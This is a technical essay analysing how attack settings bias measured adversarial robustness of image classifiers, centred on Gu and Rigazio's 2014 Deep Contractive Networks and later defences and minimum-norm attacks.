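Let w be the length of the weight vector of a linear classifier with two labels, and let d be an image's distance from the boundary. Moving the image a distance t straight towards the boundary reduces the gap between the two logits to w(d − t), so the cross-entropy loss for the other label is ln(1 + e^(w(d−t))). As t increases, this loss falls at the rate wσ(w(d − t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the boundary, the rate is w/2 because σ(0) = ½. This calculation ignores the limits on pixel values.

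If the objective contains the plain norm, the penalty is ct, which grows at rate c everywhere. The minimum lies beyond the boundary exactly when c is less than w/2. This threshold does not depend on the distance d, so it is the same for every image. Below it, every perturbation overshoots the boundary by the same amount, ln(w/c − 1)/w, which shrinks to zero as c approaches w/2. One well-tuned constant therefore gives the correct distance for every image, and skipping the search for each image loses no accuracy.

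If the objective contains the squared norm, the penalty is ct², which grows at the rate 2ct. At the boundary this rate is 2cd, so the critical constant is the c for which 2cd = w/2, namely

c = w / (4d).

The c an image needs depends on its distance. An image at distance 3 needs a c one third as large as an image at distance 1. A constant small enough for the far images is therefore too small for the near ones, and their perturbations overshoot.

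Suppose w = 4 and four images lie at distances d of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. To change all four labels, c must be just under 1/3. Setting the two rates equal then gives t = 6σ(4(d − t)), which must be solved numerically for each image.

| True distance | Critical constant (weight on the squared distance) | Distance found with c just under 1/3 | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 0.23 |
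| 2 | 0.5 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Mean: 1.875 | | Mean: 2.05 | Mean: 0.17 |

In a second model, all four images lie at a distance of 1.875. They share a critical constant of 0.53, so the attack measures each distance exactly. The two models have the same average distance, but the first appears 9 per cent more robust because its distances are uneven. This difference is larger than the one between the two fully connected networks in the 2014 comparison, which are less than 4 per cent apart.

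Retuning c for each model doesn't fully remove the effect of logit scale either. If the four-image model had logits ten times larger, with w = 40 and the same boundary, the retuned attack would report a mean of 1.90, 1 per cent too high. With w = 1 it would report 2.34, about 25 per cent too high. Moving past the boundary keeps reducing cross-entropy appreciably until the logit gap is several units wide, and a flatter model needs a longer move to reach that gap. So with a squared norm, flattening a network's logits raises its score even if the boundary doesn't move. This could affect the Deep Contractive Networks, whose penalty is meant to flatten the network's response.

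In the linear case, the overshoot lies along the straight line back to the original image, so bisection can correct it by shortening the perturbation until the label is about to change back. Ten halvings take ten forward passes per image and no gradients, and they recover all four distances in the table to within about 0.003. In a deep network, bisection removes only the excess along that line and does not correct any error in the perturbation's direction. Gu and Rigazio do not mention such a step.

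### Deep networks, and the form each paper prints

In a deep network the slope of the logits differs from image to image, so the critical constant varies even with a plain norm. For an image with slope w near the boundary, it is about w/2. The shared constant c must be small enough for the images with the smallest slopes, so steeper ones overshoot the boundary. If c is just under half the smallest slope, the overshoot, ln(w/c − 1)/w, never exceeds about 0.56 divided by the smallest slope, whatever the images' distances from the boundary. If the smallest slope is 4, the largest possible overshoot is 0.14, for an image whose slope is about 9. With a squared norm, the critical constant depends on both the slope and the distance of each image, and the overshoot can be larger.

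It would therefore help to know whether each group used a plain or a squared norm. Szegedy and colleagues print a plain norm, as do Gu and Rigazio. Tabacof and Valle also use one when they state the underlying problem of finding the smallest distortion. Carlini and Wagner square the norm when they restate the 2013 method and in their final L2 attack, but not in their own general objective. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* presents the 2013 problem as minimising the squared distance subject to the label condition. Squaring doesn't change the solution to that problem, because the shortest perturbation also has the smallest square. It makes a difference only when the distance and the loss are added together.

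Gu and Rigazio may not have run the formula exactly as printed. Their definition of distortion already seems to lack a square root. There is also a practical reason to square the norm. The plain norm has no gradient at r = 0, the natural starting point for the attack, so a program that uses it has to start slightly away from the original image or treat that point as a special case.

The four ordinary networks have error rates of 99.6 to 100 per cent on their adversarial examples, which fits a plain norm slightly better than a squared one. With a squared norm and widely spread distances, the error rate should fall gradually as c rises, so the largest acceptable c should leave it barely above 99 per cent. With a plain norm and similar slopes, the attack would start to fail on nearly all the images at about the same c, so the largest acceptable c could leave the rate close to 100 per cent. But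 the same rates could also result from trying only a few widely spaced values of c, or from tuning c on images that were harder to attack than the rest.

Coarse tuning would lengthen the measured distances. In the linear case with a plain norm, using half the critical constant adds (ln 3)/w to every distance, or 0.27 when w = 4. If the chosen constant were close to the critical value for one network and well below it for another, the comparison would favour the second.

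### Images that keep their label, and the choice of target

The 99 per cent condition allows up to 1 per cent of the images to keep their correct label. This is sensible, especially with a squared norm, because otherwise the most distant image in a dataset could inflate the distances found for all the others. If the dataset in the table contained a fifth image at distance 6, changing its label too would require lowering c from 1/3 to 1/6, which would raise the mean distance found for the original four images from 2.05 to 2.25.

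A failed perturbation stops short of the boundary, so its length is less than the image's distance to the boundary. Gu and Rigazio include every image in the sum they minimise when tuning c, but they do not explain how failures enter the reported averages. This hardly matters here because few perturbations failed. The highest failure rate was for the autoencoder network, where 0.4 per cent of the images kept their label. If those images lay at twice the average distance, leaving them out would lower the average by 0.4 per cent, and counting them as zero would lower it by 0.8 per cent.

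When attacks succeed less often, the way failures are counted can reverse a comparison. Carlini and Wagner average over successful attacks only. When they attacked MNIST digits using the hardest target label for each, one of their loss functions succeeded 18 per cent of the time, with a mean distance of 2.93. Their best loss function always succeeded, with a mean of 6.03. The weaker attack has the smaller mean because it succeeded only on the easy cases. Requiring an error rate of 99 per cent largely prevents this.

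Gu and Rigazio also do not explain how they picked the target label l in their objective, which is a bigger gap in the description. Their condition on the error rate accepts any wrong label. With Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on an MNIST network, the mean distance was 1.36 for the nearest of the nine wrong labels, 1.76 (about 30 per cent longer) for a random one and 2.60 for the farthest. If Gu and Rigazio used the same rule for every network, their comparison remains meaningful, although the averages may not be comparable with those in other papers. Random targets probably also make the distances vary more, which would increase the overshoot if the norm was squared.

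### Fixed constants in later work

Papers that introduced new attacks often kept searching for a constant for each image. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) introduced an attack that minimises the perturbation's squared L2 norm, plus β times its L1 norm, plus C times the loss. For both this attack and Carlini and Wagner's, they ran nine search steps over C for each image, starting at 0.001, with 1,000 iterations per step. They fixed β at 0.001 for every image in their main comparisons on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Fixing β is different from fixing C, because β sets the mixture of norms used as the distance, and it has to be the same for all images if their distances are to be comparable.

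Some software toolboxes dropped the search or made it optional. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a manual for a collection of attacks, describes a binary search over the constant C that stops when C exceeds an upper limit. CleverHans lets users set the number of search steps and the starting constant, so a user who sets only one step gets a fixed constant.

Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, implements Carlini and Wagner's attack with one constant for every image, set to 1 by default. It omits the search for a constant because it takes too long, according to a note in the code. The code also contains a warning that the default rarely produces adversarial images and that users should try a higher value "like 1". Since the default is already 1, the warning is presumably left over from a version with a smaller default.

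Using a default constant of 1 for every dataset and network is a cruder shortcut than the 2014 protocol. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack minimises the squared distance plus C times the logit gap. For a linear classifier, this sum is t² + Cw(d − t) up to the boundary, where t is the distance moved, d is the distance to the boundary and w is the rate at which the gap shrinks. The attack reaches the boundary only if C is at least 2d/w. A constant large enough for an undefended network can therefore be too small for a robust one, which has a larger d and may also have a smaller w. If C exceeds 2d/w, any overshoot comes from the optimisation algorithm, as with the plain norm.

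Cinà and colleagues tested this implementation on five CIFAR-10 networks, alongside versions of the same attack from other toolboxes. They generally kept each toolbox's default settings but limited each attack to 2,000 passes per image. Their optimality score is 100 when an attack matches the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image, and it falls as the distances get longer. The table gives this score, with the success rate in brackets.

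| Network | Torchattacks (one constant) | CleverHans (search) | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 65.3 (100%) | 95.5 (100%) | 84.8 (99.5%) |
| Certified defence | 60.3 (73.1%) | 44.0 (76.3%) | 46.6 (71.5%) |
| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 44.8 (100%) | 95.2 (100%) | 88.6 (99.4%) |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 69.3 (51.4%) | 61.2 (59.8%) | 58.0 (36.9%) |
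| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 84.4 (72.9%) | 95.5 (99.2%) | 68.8 (61.2%) |

On the undefended network, the attack with a single constant always succeeded, but the distances it found were much larger than the smallest known. On the network in the last row, it failed on more than a quarter of the images, while the CleverHans version failed on fewer than 1 per cent. Both rows are consistent with the calculation if the constant is large enough for the first network but too small for many images on the second.

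The success rates also count images that the network already misclassified. On the network with obscured gradients, an attack that made one forward pass and computed no gradients had a success rate of 34.5 per cent, so the network misclassified roughly that share before any attack. Torchattacks therefore changed the label of only about a quarter of the images that the network had classified correctly.

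However, the results do not isolate the effect of the constant. Torchattacks used 201 forward passes per image on the undefended network, compared with 1,000 for CleverHans, so some of the difference may come from stopping earlier. In the second and fourth rows, the single constant has a higher optimality score than either version with a search, perhaps because a search divides the limited passes among several values of C.

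In 2018, Rony and colleagues tried a single run with a tuned constant on MNIST. This is a closer parallel to the 2014 protocol. The mean distance was 14 per cent longer than with the full search, but the run had only 100 iterations, so the fixed constant accounts for at most part of the difference.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* recommends publishing the value of every attack setting, because a good robustness score may only reflect a weak attack. Gu and Rigazio do not list the constants they chose, so anyone repeating their measurements has to retune c for each network and cannot check whether the original values were equally close to the critical ones.

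## What the fixed-constant comparison of 2014 found

Gu and Rigazio applied the fixed-constant protocol to 15 MNIST networks. Four were ordinary networks. Three of these, N100-100-10, N200-200-10 and AE400-10, have the same layer sizes as three networks from 2013, and the first two use ReLU units. The fourth, ConvNet, has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a fully connected layer and a softmax layer. Gu and Rigazio also measured each of the four with a separate autoencoder in front, and again after retraining with the contractive penalty. The last three networks are versions of N200-200-10 trained with random noise.

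The table gives average distortion as root-mean-square change per pixel, with the error rate on clean test images in brackets.

| Network | Ordinary training | Autoencoder in front | Contractive penalty | Gain from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 0.084 (1.8%) | 0.049 (2.1%) | 0.107 (2.3%) | 27% |
| N200-200-10 | 0.087 (1.6%) | 0.051 (1.9%) | 0.102 (2.0%) | 17% |
| AE400-10 | 0.098 (2.0%) | 0.043 (2.1%) | 0.106 (2.0%) | 8% |
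| ConvNet | 0.095 (0.9%) | 0.038 (1.1%) | 0.106 (1.2%) | 12% |

The ordinary networks' distances are within 17 per cent of one another, with L2 norms from 2.4 to 2.7. The first three networks are in the same order as in the 2013 measurements, but every distance is 14 to 45 per cent longer than its 2013 counterpart. The gap of 0.003 between the two fully connected networks is too small to rank them, since Szegedy and colleagues' two copies of one design differed by 0.004. The most accurate and least accurate networks have the two longest distances, so distance doesn't follow accuracy here either.

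### Old adversarial examples and new ones

Gu and Rigazio first tried to repair adversarial images before they reached the classifier. Blurring with a kernel of size 5 cut the error rate of N100-100-10 on its adversarial examples from 99.9 to 43.5 per cent, but raised its error rate on clean images from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent.

An autoencoder did much better. It had three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 256 units, and was trained to turn adversarial training images back into the originals and to leave clean images unchanged. On adversarial versions of test images, the error rate fell to between 2.2 and 2.7 per cent when the autoencoder had been trained on examples made for the same network, and to at most 9.2 per cent when it had been trained on another network's examples. Every combination therefore removed at least 90 per cent of the adversarial errors. Even an autoencoder trained only to remove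 Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the error rate to between 4.9 and 11.5 per cent.

An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer neural network, and an attack can compute gradients through all of it. Although the autoencoders came close to a solution when judged by the number of images recovered, Gu and Rigazio's new attacks on the combined networks found average distances 41 to 60 per cent shorter than for the classifiers alone. The two classifiers with the longest average distances on their own had the shortest once combined with an autoencoder. Clean error rose by at most about 0.3 percentage points, too little to reveal the loss of robustness.

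The two tests disagree because a recovery count checks one fixed point per image, chosen to lie just across the old classifier's boundary, and the combined network has a different boundary. Its autoencoder had learned to undo the changes that worked against the classifier alone, but its training did not limit its response to other changes, so it could amplify them.

The two-pixel classifier used earlier shows this. The image (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 from the boundary, and the shortest change that reaches it is (−0.36, −0.48). A simple cleaning step in front of the classifier could leave the image itself unchanged, delete any change along that direction, and convert any change at right angles to it into one twice as long along the deleted direction. It would turn the old adversarial example back into the original image, so the recovery rate would be 100 per cent. But the change (−0.24, 0.18), which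 is only 0.3 long, would now reach the boundary, so the cleaning step would have halved the distance.

Gu and Rigazio similarly suggest that the autoencoder had more blind spots because its training took no account of the classification task. They report the same weakness for the noise-removing autoencoder but give no distances for it.

The most secure result in the paper is that the combined networks are more fragile than the individual ones. An attack can overestimate a distance but can't underestimate it, so the true distances for the combined networks are no longer than the short ones measured. For ConvNet to have been just as fragile on its own, the attack would have had to overestimate its true average distance by a factor of 2.5. For N100-100-10, the factor is 1.7. An imperfectly tuned constant could hardly have caused such large errors for all four individual networks without also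 inflating the distances for the combined ones.

Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks defeated defensive distillation, later advised anyone proposing a defence to attack the defended model directly with a powerful attack. They also recommended building high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and showing that these fail on the defended one. The 2014 autoencoders would have done fairly well if judged only by a test of this second kind.

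### The Deep Contractive Network

Since cleaning the input had failed, Gu and Rigazio changed how the classifier itself learned. They wanted to minimise

loss + λ‖∂y/∂x‖,

summed over the training images. Here ∂y/∂x is the Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how fast each of the ten outputs changes with each of the 784 pixels. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the overall slope. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty during training and has nothing to do with the attack's constant c. The idea comes from the contractive autoencoder, which applies such a penalty to its hidden layer.

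A small Jacobian should move the boundary farther from an image for the same reason that small weights do in the linear formula. Suppose the outputs are logits and the norm of their Jacobian stays below K everywhere near the image. The gap between two logits can then shrink by at most √2·K per unit of distance. If the correct logit exceeds the next largest by g, the image is therefore at least g/(√2·K) from the boundary. With g = 6 and K = 3, this minimum distance is 1.41, and halving K with the same g doubles it to 2.83.

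The penalty doesn't guarantee this, because it acts only at the training images. The network's output can be flat there and steep a short distance away. Shrinking all the logits also lowers the Jacobian without moving the boundary, since the gap between the top logit and the others shrinks in proportion. The classification loss works against that, because it falls as the gap grows. The problem is worse if y means the softmax probabilities, since softmax is nearly flat wherever one class has a probability close to 1. Larger logits would then lower the penalty at the training images without moving the boundary.

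Gu and Rigazio considered the full penalty too expensive to compute, so they penalised each layer separately:

loss + Σ λⱼ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖,

where hⱼ is the output of layer j. By the chain rule, the full Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and its norm can't exceed the product of their norms. Making every layer flat therefore makes the whole network flat. The layer terms are easy to calculate. In a ReLU layer, a unit that is on contributes its own weights and a unit that is off contributes zeros, so the penalty amounts to a form of weight decay that skips inactive units.

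This approximation can penalize a network that is already flat. Suppose one layer stretches the first of two inputs threefold and shrinks the second threefold, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the inputs unchanged, but the product of their largest stretching factors is 9. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, make the general point that layer-by-layer limits constrain a network more tightly than robustness requires, which reduces its expressive power. Gu and Rigazio concede that their version limits the network's capacity and may not reach the optimum of the full objective.

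The contractive networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. Their error on unperturbed images rose by as much as 0.5 percentage points, or about 50 more mistakes in 10,000 test images. The attack needed distortions 8 to 27 per cent larger to change their predictions than it needed for the original networks.

### Noise instead of a penalty

Gu and Rigazio also trained N200-200-10 with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary training gave an average distortion of 0.087. Noise on the pixels raised it to 0.095, and noise on the pixels and every hidden layer raised it to 0.099. The contractive penalty alone gave 0.102, and the penalty combined with pixel noise gave 0.108, with a clean error of 2.2 per cent.

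They conclude that the contractive network is more robust than one trained with noise. But its advantage over a network trained with noise at every layer is only 0.003, with both at a clean error of 2.0 per cent. The two ordinary fully connected networks differ by at least as much.

Similar results are what the theory predicts. Take a network with a single output f, a target t and squared error as the loss. For small noise ξ, f(x + ξ) is approximately f(x) + g·ξ, where g is the gradient of f. The term g·ξ averages zero and has variance σ²‖g‖², so the average loss is

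(f(x) − t)² + σ²‖g‖².

Noise with σ = 0.1 thus acts like a penalty of weight 0.01 on the squared gradient. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) cites a more general result of this kind, which holds under certain conditions. The match is only rough here because noise of this size has an L2 norm of about 2.8, which is larger than the average adversarial change for this network and hardly small enough for a linear approximation. Gu and Rigazio preferred the penalty because it is more efficient than training with noise, which needs many passes through the data.

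### How much the gains are worth

None of these figures come with repeated runs or error bars. The gains from the contractive penalty range from 0.008 to 0.023, and the closest available measure of noise is the 0.004 gap from 2013. By that standard, the gain for AE400-10 is doubtful and the gain for N100-100-10 probably isn't chance. All four networks improved, which is also some evidence of an effect. If the penalty had no effect and each network were equally likely to improve or worsen, all four would improve one time in sixteen.

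A bias that affects all four networks in the same way is harder to rule out. If the attack used a squared norm, flattening a network increases its measured distances. In the earlier four-image example, they grew by 14 per cent when the slope fell from 4 to 1. An effect of that size would account for the whole gain of AE400-10 and of ConvNet, and most of the gain of N200-200-10. Nobody knows how much flatter the contractive networks were, so this bias is possible but its size can't be estimated.

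The gains in distance also follow the same order as the losses in accuracy. N100-100-10 had the largest of both, followed by N200-200-10, ConvNet and AE400-10. The penalty may have acted more strongly on some networks than others. If so, the differences between the four gains are weak evidence of which architecture benefits most from it. The penalty probably did lengthen the true distances somewhat, but 27 per cent is a better estimate of its best effect than of its usual one.

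### Training objective or topology

Gu and Rigazio conclude that sensitivity to adversarial examples has more to do with the training procedure and objective than with topology, meaning the arrangement of layers. But in their own figures, the two effects are the same size. Under ordinary training, the distance varies by up to 0.014 across the four architectures, and adding the penalty lengthens it by an average of 0.014.

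The narrower spread between architectures is better support. With the penalty, all four networks fall between 0.102 and 0.107, a range almost two thirds smaller than without it. But this could be a coincidence, because there are only four networks and the penalties may have differed in strength.

The combined networks show by far the largest effect, a loss of 0.035 to 0.057, which Gu and Rigazio attribute to a failure of training. That is plausible, but putting an autoencoder in front also changes the topology. They don't report the obvious control, which would be to train the same stack of layers end to end on the classification task and measure its distance.

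Later results for larger networks support the conclusion much more strongly. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared ImageNet classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an L∞ size of 4/255. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and two sizes of Swin Transformer, a newer attention-based design, all scored 0 per cent after ordinary training. Versions with adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images that an attack creates afresh at each update, scored 35, 56 and 60 per cent. Training therefore determined whether these networks had any robustness. Architecture may still have affected how robust they were, but the ResNet and the transformers were also trained with different recipes.

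### What became of the penalty

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) describes the contractive penalty as hard to compute efficiently for wide layers, because the amount of computation grows with the product of neighbouring layer sizes. It adds that the penalty tends to limit what the network can learn and so lowers test accuracy.

Its successors mostly went back to the full objective that Gu and Rigazio had considered too computationally demanding. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) penalises the Jacobian of the whole network in a second phase after ordinary training, so the method also works on existing networks. Combining it with adversarial training improved robustness further.

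The two approaches are related. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that one form of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the network's operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a small perturbation. Their proof covers a loss on the difference between clean and perturbed logits, not the usual classification loss. The result suggests that the 2014 penalty targeted roughly the right quantity, but only roughly, because the Frobenius norm adds up the slopes in all directions and an attacker needs only the steepest.

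For years, gradient penalties fell well short of adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the gap to ReLU. They trained versions of ResNet-50 with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. With ReLU, the network reached 6.8 per cent robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy fell to 17 per cent. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, robust accuracy was 30.0 per cent and clean accuracy 60.3 per cent. The choice made little difference to adversarial training, which gave 31.6 per cent robust accuracy with ReLU and 32.6 per cent with GELU. A ReLU network's slope jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so gradient descent can't reliably reduce it. At least two of the 2014 networks used ReLU, although the layer-by-layer penalty acts directly on the weights and may be less affected.

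On a Swin Transformer, which already uses smooth units, training with the penalty gave 51.6 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 56.1 per cent for adversarial training, and took about 60 per cent as much computation. At the smaller perturbation size of 1/255, the gap was 0.4 percentage points. This is the approach's best result on a large dataset among the comparisons here, and the training used no perturbed images.

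Other recent results are more modest. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compared several Jacobian penalties on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and averaged over three runs. Under a weak attack of two gradient steps, the Frobenius penalty raised accuracy from 11.7 to 13.3 per cent. The paper's own penalty, which targets the largest row of the Jacobian, raised it to 14.5 per cent. The reported errors are between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so the improvements are probably real, but a stronger attack could well erase them.

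Johnson and Rim returned to MNIST in August 2026 with a convolutional network and a penalty that needs no input gradients. Their method uses the pattern of active units to find sensitive directions and penalises changes in the output along them. Training took 12.7 seconds per pass through the data, against 110.5 for adversarial training with 40 attack steps. For changes of up to about 1 per cent of the image's L2 norm, the two methods gave practically the same robust accuracy. At 15 per cent, an L2 norm of about 1.4, accuracy was 60 per cent with the penalty, 76 per cent with adversarial training and 18 per cent with ordinary training. Johnson and Rim expected this kind of decline because the penalty describes the network only close to the original image. The 2014 penalty has the same limitation, and the contractive networks have average distances of 2.9 to 3.0, about twice the largest change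 in this test.

Adversarial training therefore remains the standard defence, although it lowers accuracy and requires more computation. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an L∞ perturbation size of 8/255 has 75.3 per cent robust accuracy and 93.6 per cent clean accuracy. The models' clean accuracy is on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture, depending on the dataset and the type of perturbation.

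*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) applies a close relative of the 2014 layer-by-layer penalty, with squared norms, as a general aid to training. Across 960 runs on eight datasets with five random seeds, it gave an average test accuracy of 76.7 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent without any such aid. The tests included wrong labels and noisy signals but no attacks, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations without further testing.

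## How far the measured distance lies from the true minimum

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. If a network's average distortion rises from 0.084 to 0.107, either its boundary has moved away from the images or the attack has done worse on it. A lower bound, a distance within which provably no misclassified image exists, would help distinguish these cases but is much harder to obtain. Most evidence on how loose the upper bounds are comes from running a better attack on the same network.

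### Loss, target and failures

Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST instances, with a new search for the penalty constant each time. For three of these functions, the table gives the average distortion over successful attacks only, as printed, with the success rate in brackets.

| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
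| Gap between logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Gap between softmax probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |

The paper labels these figures L2 distortion, but they are almost certainly squared distances. One average in the same comparison is 24.01. Two MNIST images can be at most 28 apart in L2, so an attack with that average would have had to change nearly every pixel. In the paper's later experiments, the logit-gap attack has mean distances of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 for the three kinds of target. The square roots of 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, about as close as two separate runs would be.

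For random targets, replacing cross-entropy with the logit gap reduces the average measured distance from 4.35 to 3.47. If these figures are distances, cross-entropy makes the same network look 25 per cent more robust, nearly as much as the best gain from the contractive penalty in 2014 (27 per cent). If they are squared distances, the effect is about 12 per cent, still as large as the gain for ConvNet.

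Gu and Rigazio used cross-entropy, but their distances may not have been inflated by that much. The formula printed for the cross-entropy row has a minus sign in front of the target's loss, which would drive the image away from the target. Another of the seven formulas, once an obvious misprint is corrected, looks like the target's cross-entropy plus a constant. Its average L2 distance for random targets is 3.58, within 2 per cent of the logit gap's. So the 2013 loss probably inflated distances on this network by between 2 and 12 per cent.

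The choice of target matters more than the choice between these two losses. In the bottom row, the average falls as the targets get harder because it excludes failed attacks. When Carlini and Wagner instead enforced the pixel limits by clipping the pixels after each step, attacks using the same loss succeeded on 53 per cent of the hardest targets, and the average rose to 18.90.

### How defensive distillation looked robust

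Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same architecture, dividing the logits of both by a chosen constant T during training. The second network learns from the first network's output probabilities instead of the ordinary labels. After training, the second network runs without the division, which enlarges its logits by a factor of T.

In early results, the success rate of existing attacks fell from about 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. On MNIST it fell steadily as T rose, from 91 per cent at T = 1 to 24 per cent at T = 5 and 0.5 per cent at T = 100. Anyone who read these figures as a measure of distance would have concluded that almost no adversarial examples were left.

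Carlini and Wagner traced the failure of the L-BFGS attack to rounding. If a gap of 5 between two logits becomes a gap of 500, softmax gives the losing label a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and the attack stops where it started. Either dividing the logits by T again before the softmax or using the logit gap as the loss fixes this. With their own attacks, Carlini and Wagner changed the label of every image they tried. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of equal size in every pixel, still failed after the division.

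Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. The model's gradients become useless to an attack, but a small perturbation can still cross the decision boundary.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value, which is a little harsh by the standard of 2014. With distillation, the average L2 distance to a random wrong label rose by 25 per cent on MNIST and by 82 per cent, from 0.33 to 0.60, on CIFAR-10. A paper that claimed only longer distances could have reported these increases as a success, but distillation had been presented as giving near-immunity, which it did not provide.

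### Attacks without a fixed constant

Several later attacks look for the smallest perturbation without a separate search for the constant. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, has no constant at all. It treats the network as linear around the current image, uses the linear formula to find the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries, steps to it, and starts again from the new point. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes the step as

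x_{k+1} = x_k + |f_l(x_k) − f_{l₀}(x_k)| · w_k / ‖w_k‖², with w_k = ∇f_l(x_k) − ∇f_{l₀}(x_k),

where l₀ is the original label and l is the rival whose flat boundary is nearest. The attack ends at the first image with a new label, and this is its weakness. Suppose the logit gap along some line is 3 − 2t − t², where t is the distance moved. The true boundary is at t = 1. The slope at the start is −2, so the first step has length 3/2. It lands at t = 1.5, where the label has already changed, and DeepFool stops with a perturbation 50 per cent too long. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly calls it a heuristic with no guarantee of minimum distortion. When Carlini and Wagner reimplemented it, its mean distance was 2.11 on MNIST against 1.36 for their own attack, and 0.85 against 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

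DDN takes only a direction from the gradient and adjusts the distance separately. The scale of the logits therefore has little effect on the attack, which largely removes the main reason for retuning a constant for every network. Rony and colleagues entered the attack in the 2018 NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, where it came first among untargeted attacks.

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor (2021) describes in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, applies a similar idea to all four norms. It looks for the most confident misclassification within a permitted radius ε while adjusting ε towards the boundary. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), it starts from the unaltered image with ε set to infinity, so that the radius does not restrict the first steps. It then alternates between shrinking ε, for as long as the current image is adversarial, and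 moving the perturbation towards the adversarial region without leaving the radius. In Pintor's experiments, FMN clearly beat earlier attacks in L0, L1 and L∞ and roughly matched the best ones in L2.

ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks), the 2020 attack that keeps adjusting its weight on the loss, tries to solve for that weight. At the shortest successful perturbation, one particular weight exactly balances the distance against the logit gap. For the two-pixel image used earlier, that weight is 0.2. The textbook method minimises the objective fully at one weight, corrects the weight, and repeats. Rony and colleagues found this too slow to compete, so ALMA updates the perturbation and the weight together and smooths the weight with a moving average to prevent sudden changes. ALMA doesn't need the distance to have a special geometry, so it also works for distances meant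 to match human vision.

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues describe an attack that starts from a real image the network already puts in another class. It bisects the line from that image to the original to find the decision boundary, then moves along the boundary towards the original. Each step solves exactly for the point closest to the original that lies on a local flat approximation of the boundary, within the pixel limits and a short distance of the current point. Gradients are more likely to be informative near the boundary than near the original image, where a defence may have shrunk them towards zero.

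Each attack was tuned separately, with up to 96 settings for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the median L2 distance was measured over 1,000 images. The table shows the results for three MNIST networks.

| Defence | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | Boundary walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| Provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

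The ranking of the three networks depends on the attack, which is the strongest evidence here against comparisons that rest on one attack. The adversarially trained network is the most robust under Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the provable defence is the most robust under the other two. The adversarially trained network's lead over the distilled one also shrinks from threefold to 7 per cent.

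Overestimating the distance would not change the ranking if the proportion were the same for every network, but here the overestimate is at least 180 per cent for one network and perhaps as little as 2 per cent for another, on the same dataset and after careful tuning. The adversarially trained network had learned to resist L∞ changes, so an L2 score was not quite the right test of it, but that does not explain why three L2 attacks gave such different distances.

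### AttackBench

Papers that introduce new attacks usually report that they beat earlier ones, but the comparisons often involve different networks and different amounts of computation. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, limits every attack to the same 2,000 passes per image. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original code, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks.

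The optimality score treats the shortest known distances as the work of one ideal attack, and compares each real attack with it through the curve of robust accuracy against permitted size:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the accuracy on clean images, and ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the ideal attack reduces robust accuracy to zero. A and A* are the areas under the robust accuracy curves up to ε₀ for the tested attack and the ideal attack. A score of 1 means the tested attack matched the ideal one at every size up to ε₀, and 0 means it found no adversarial examples within ε₀.

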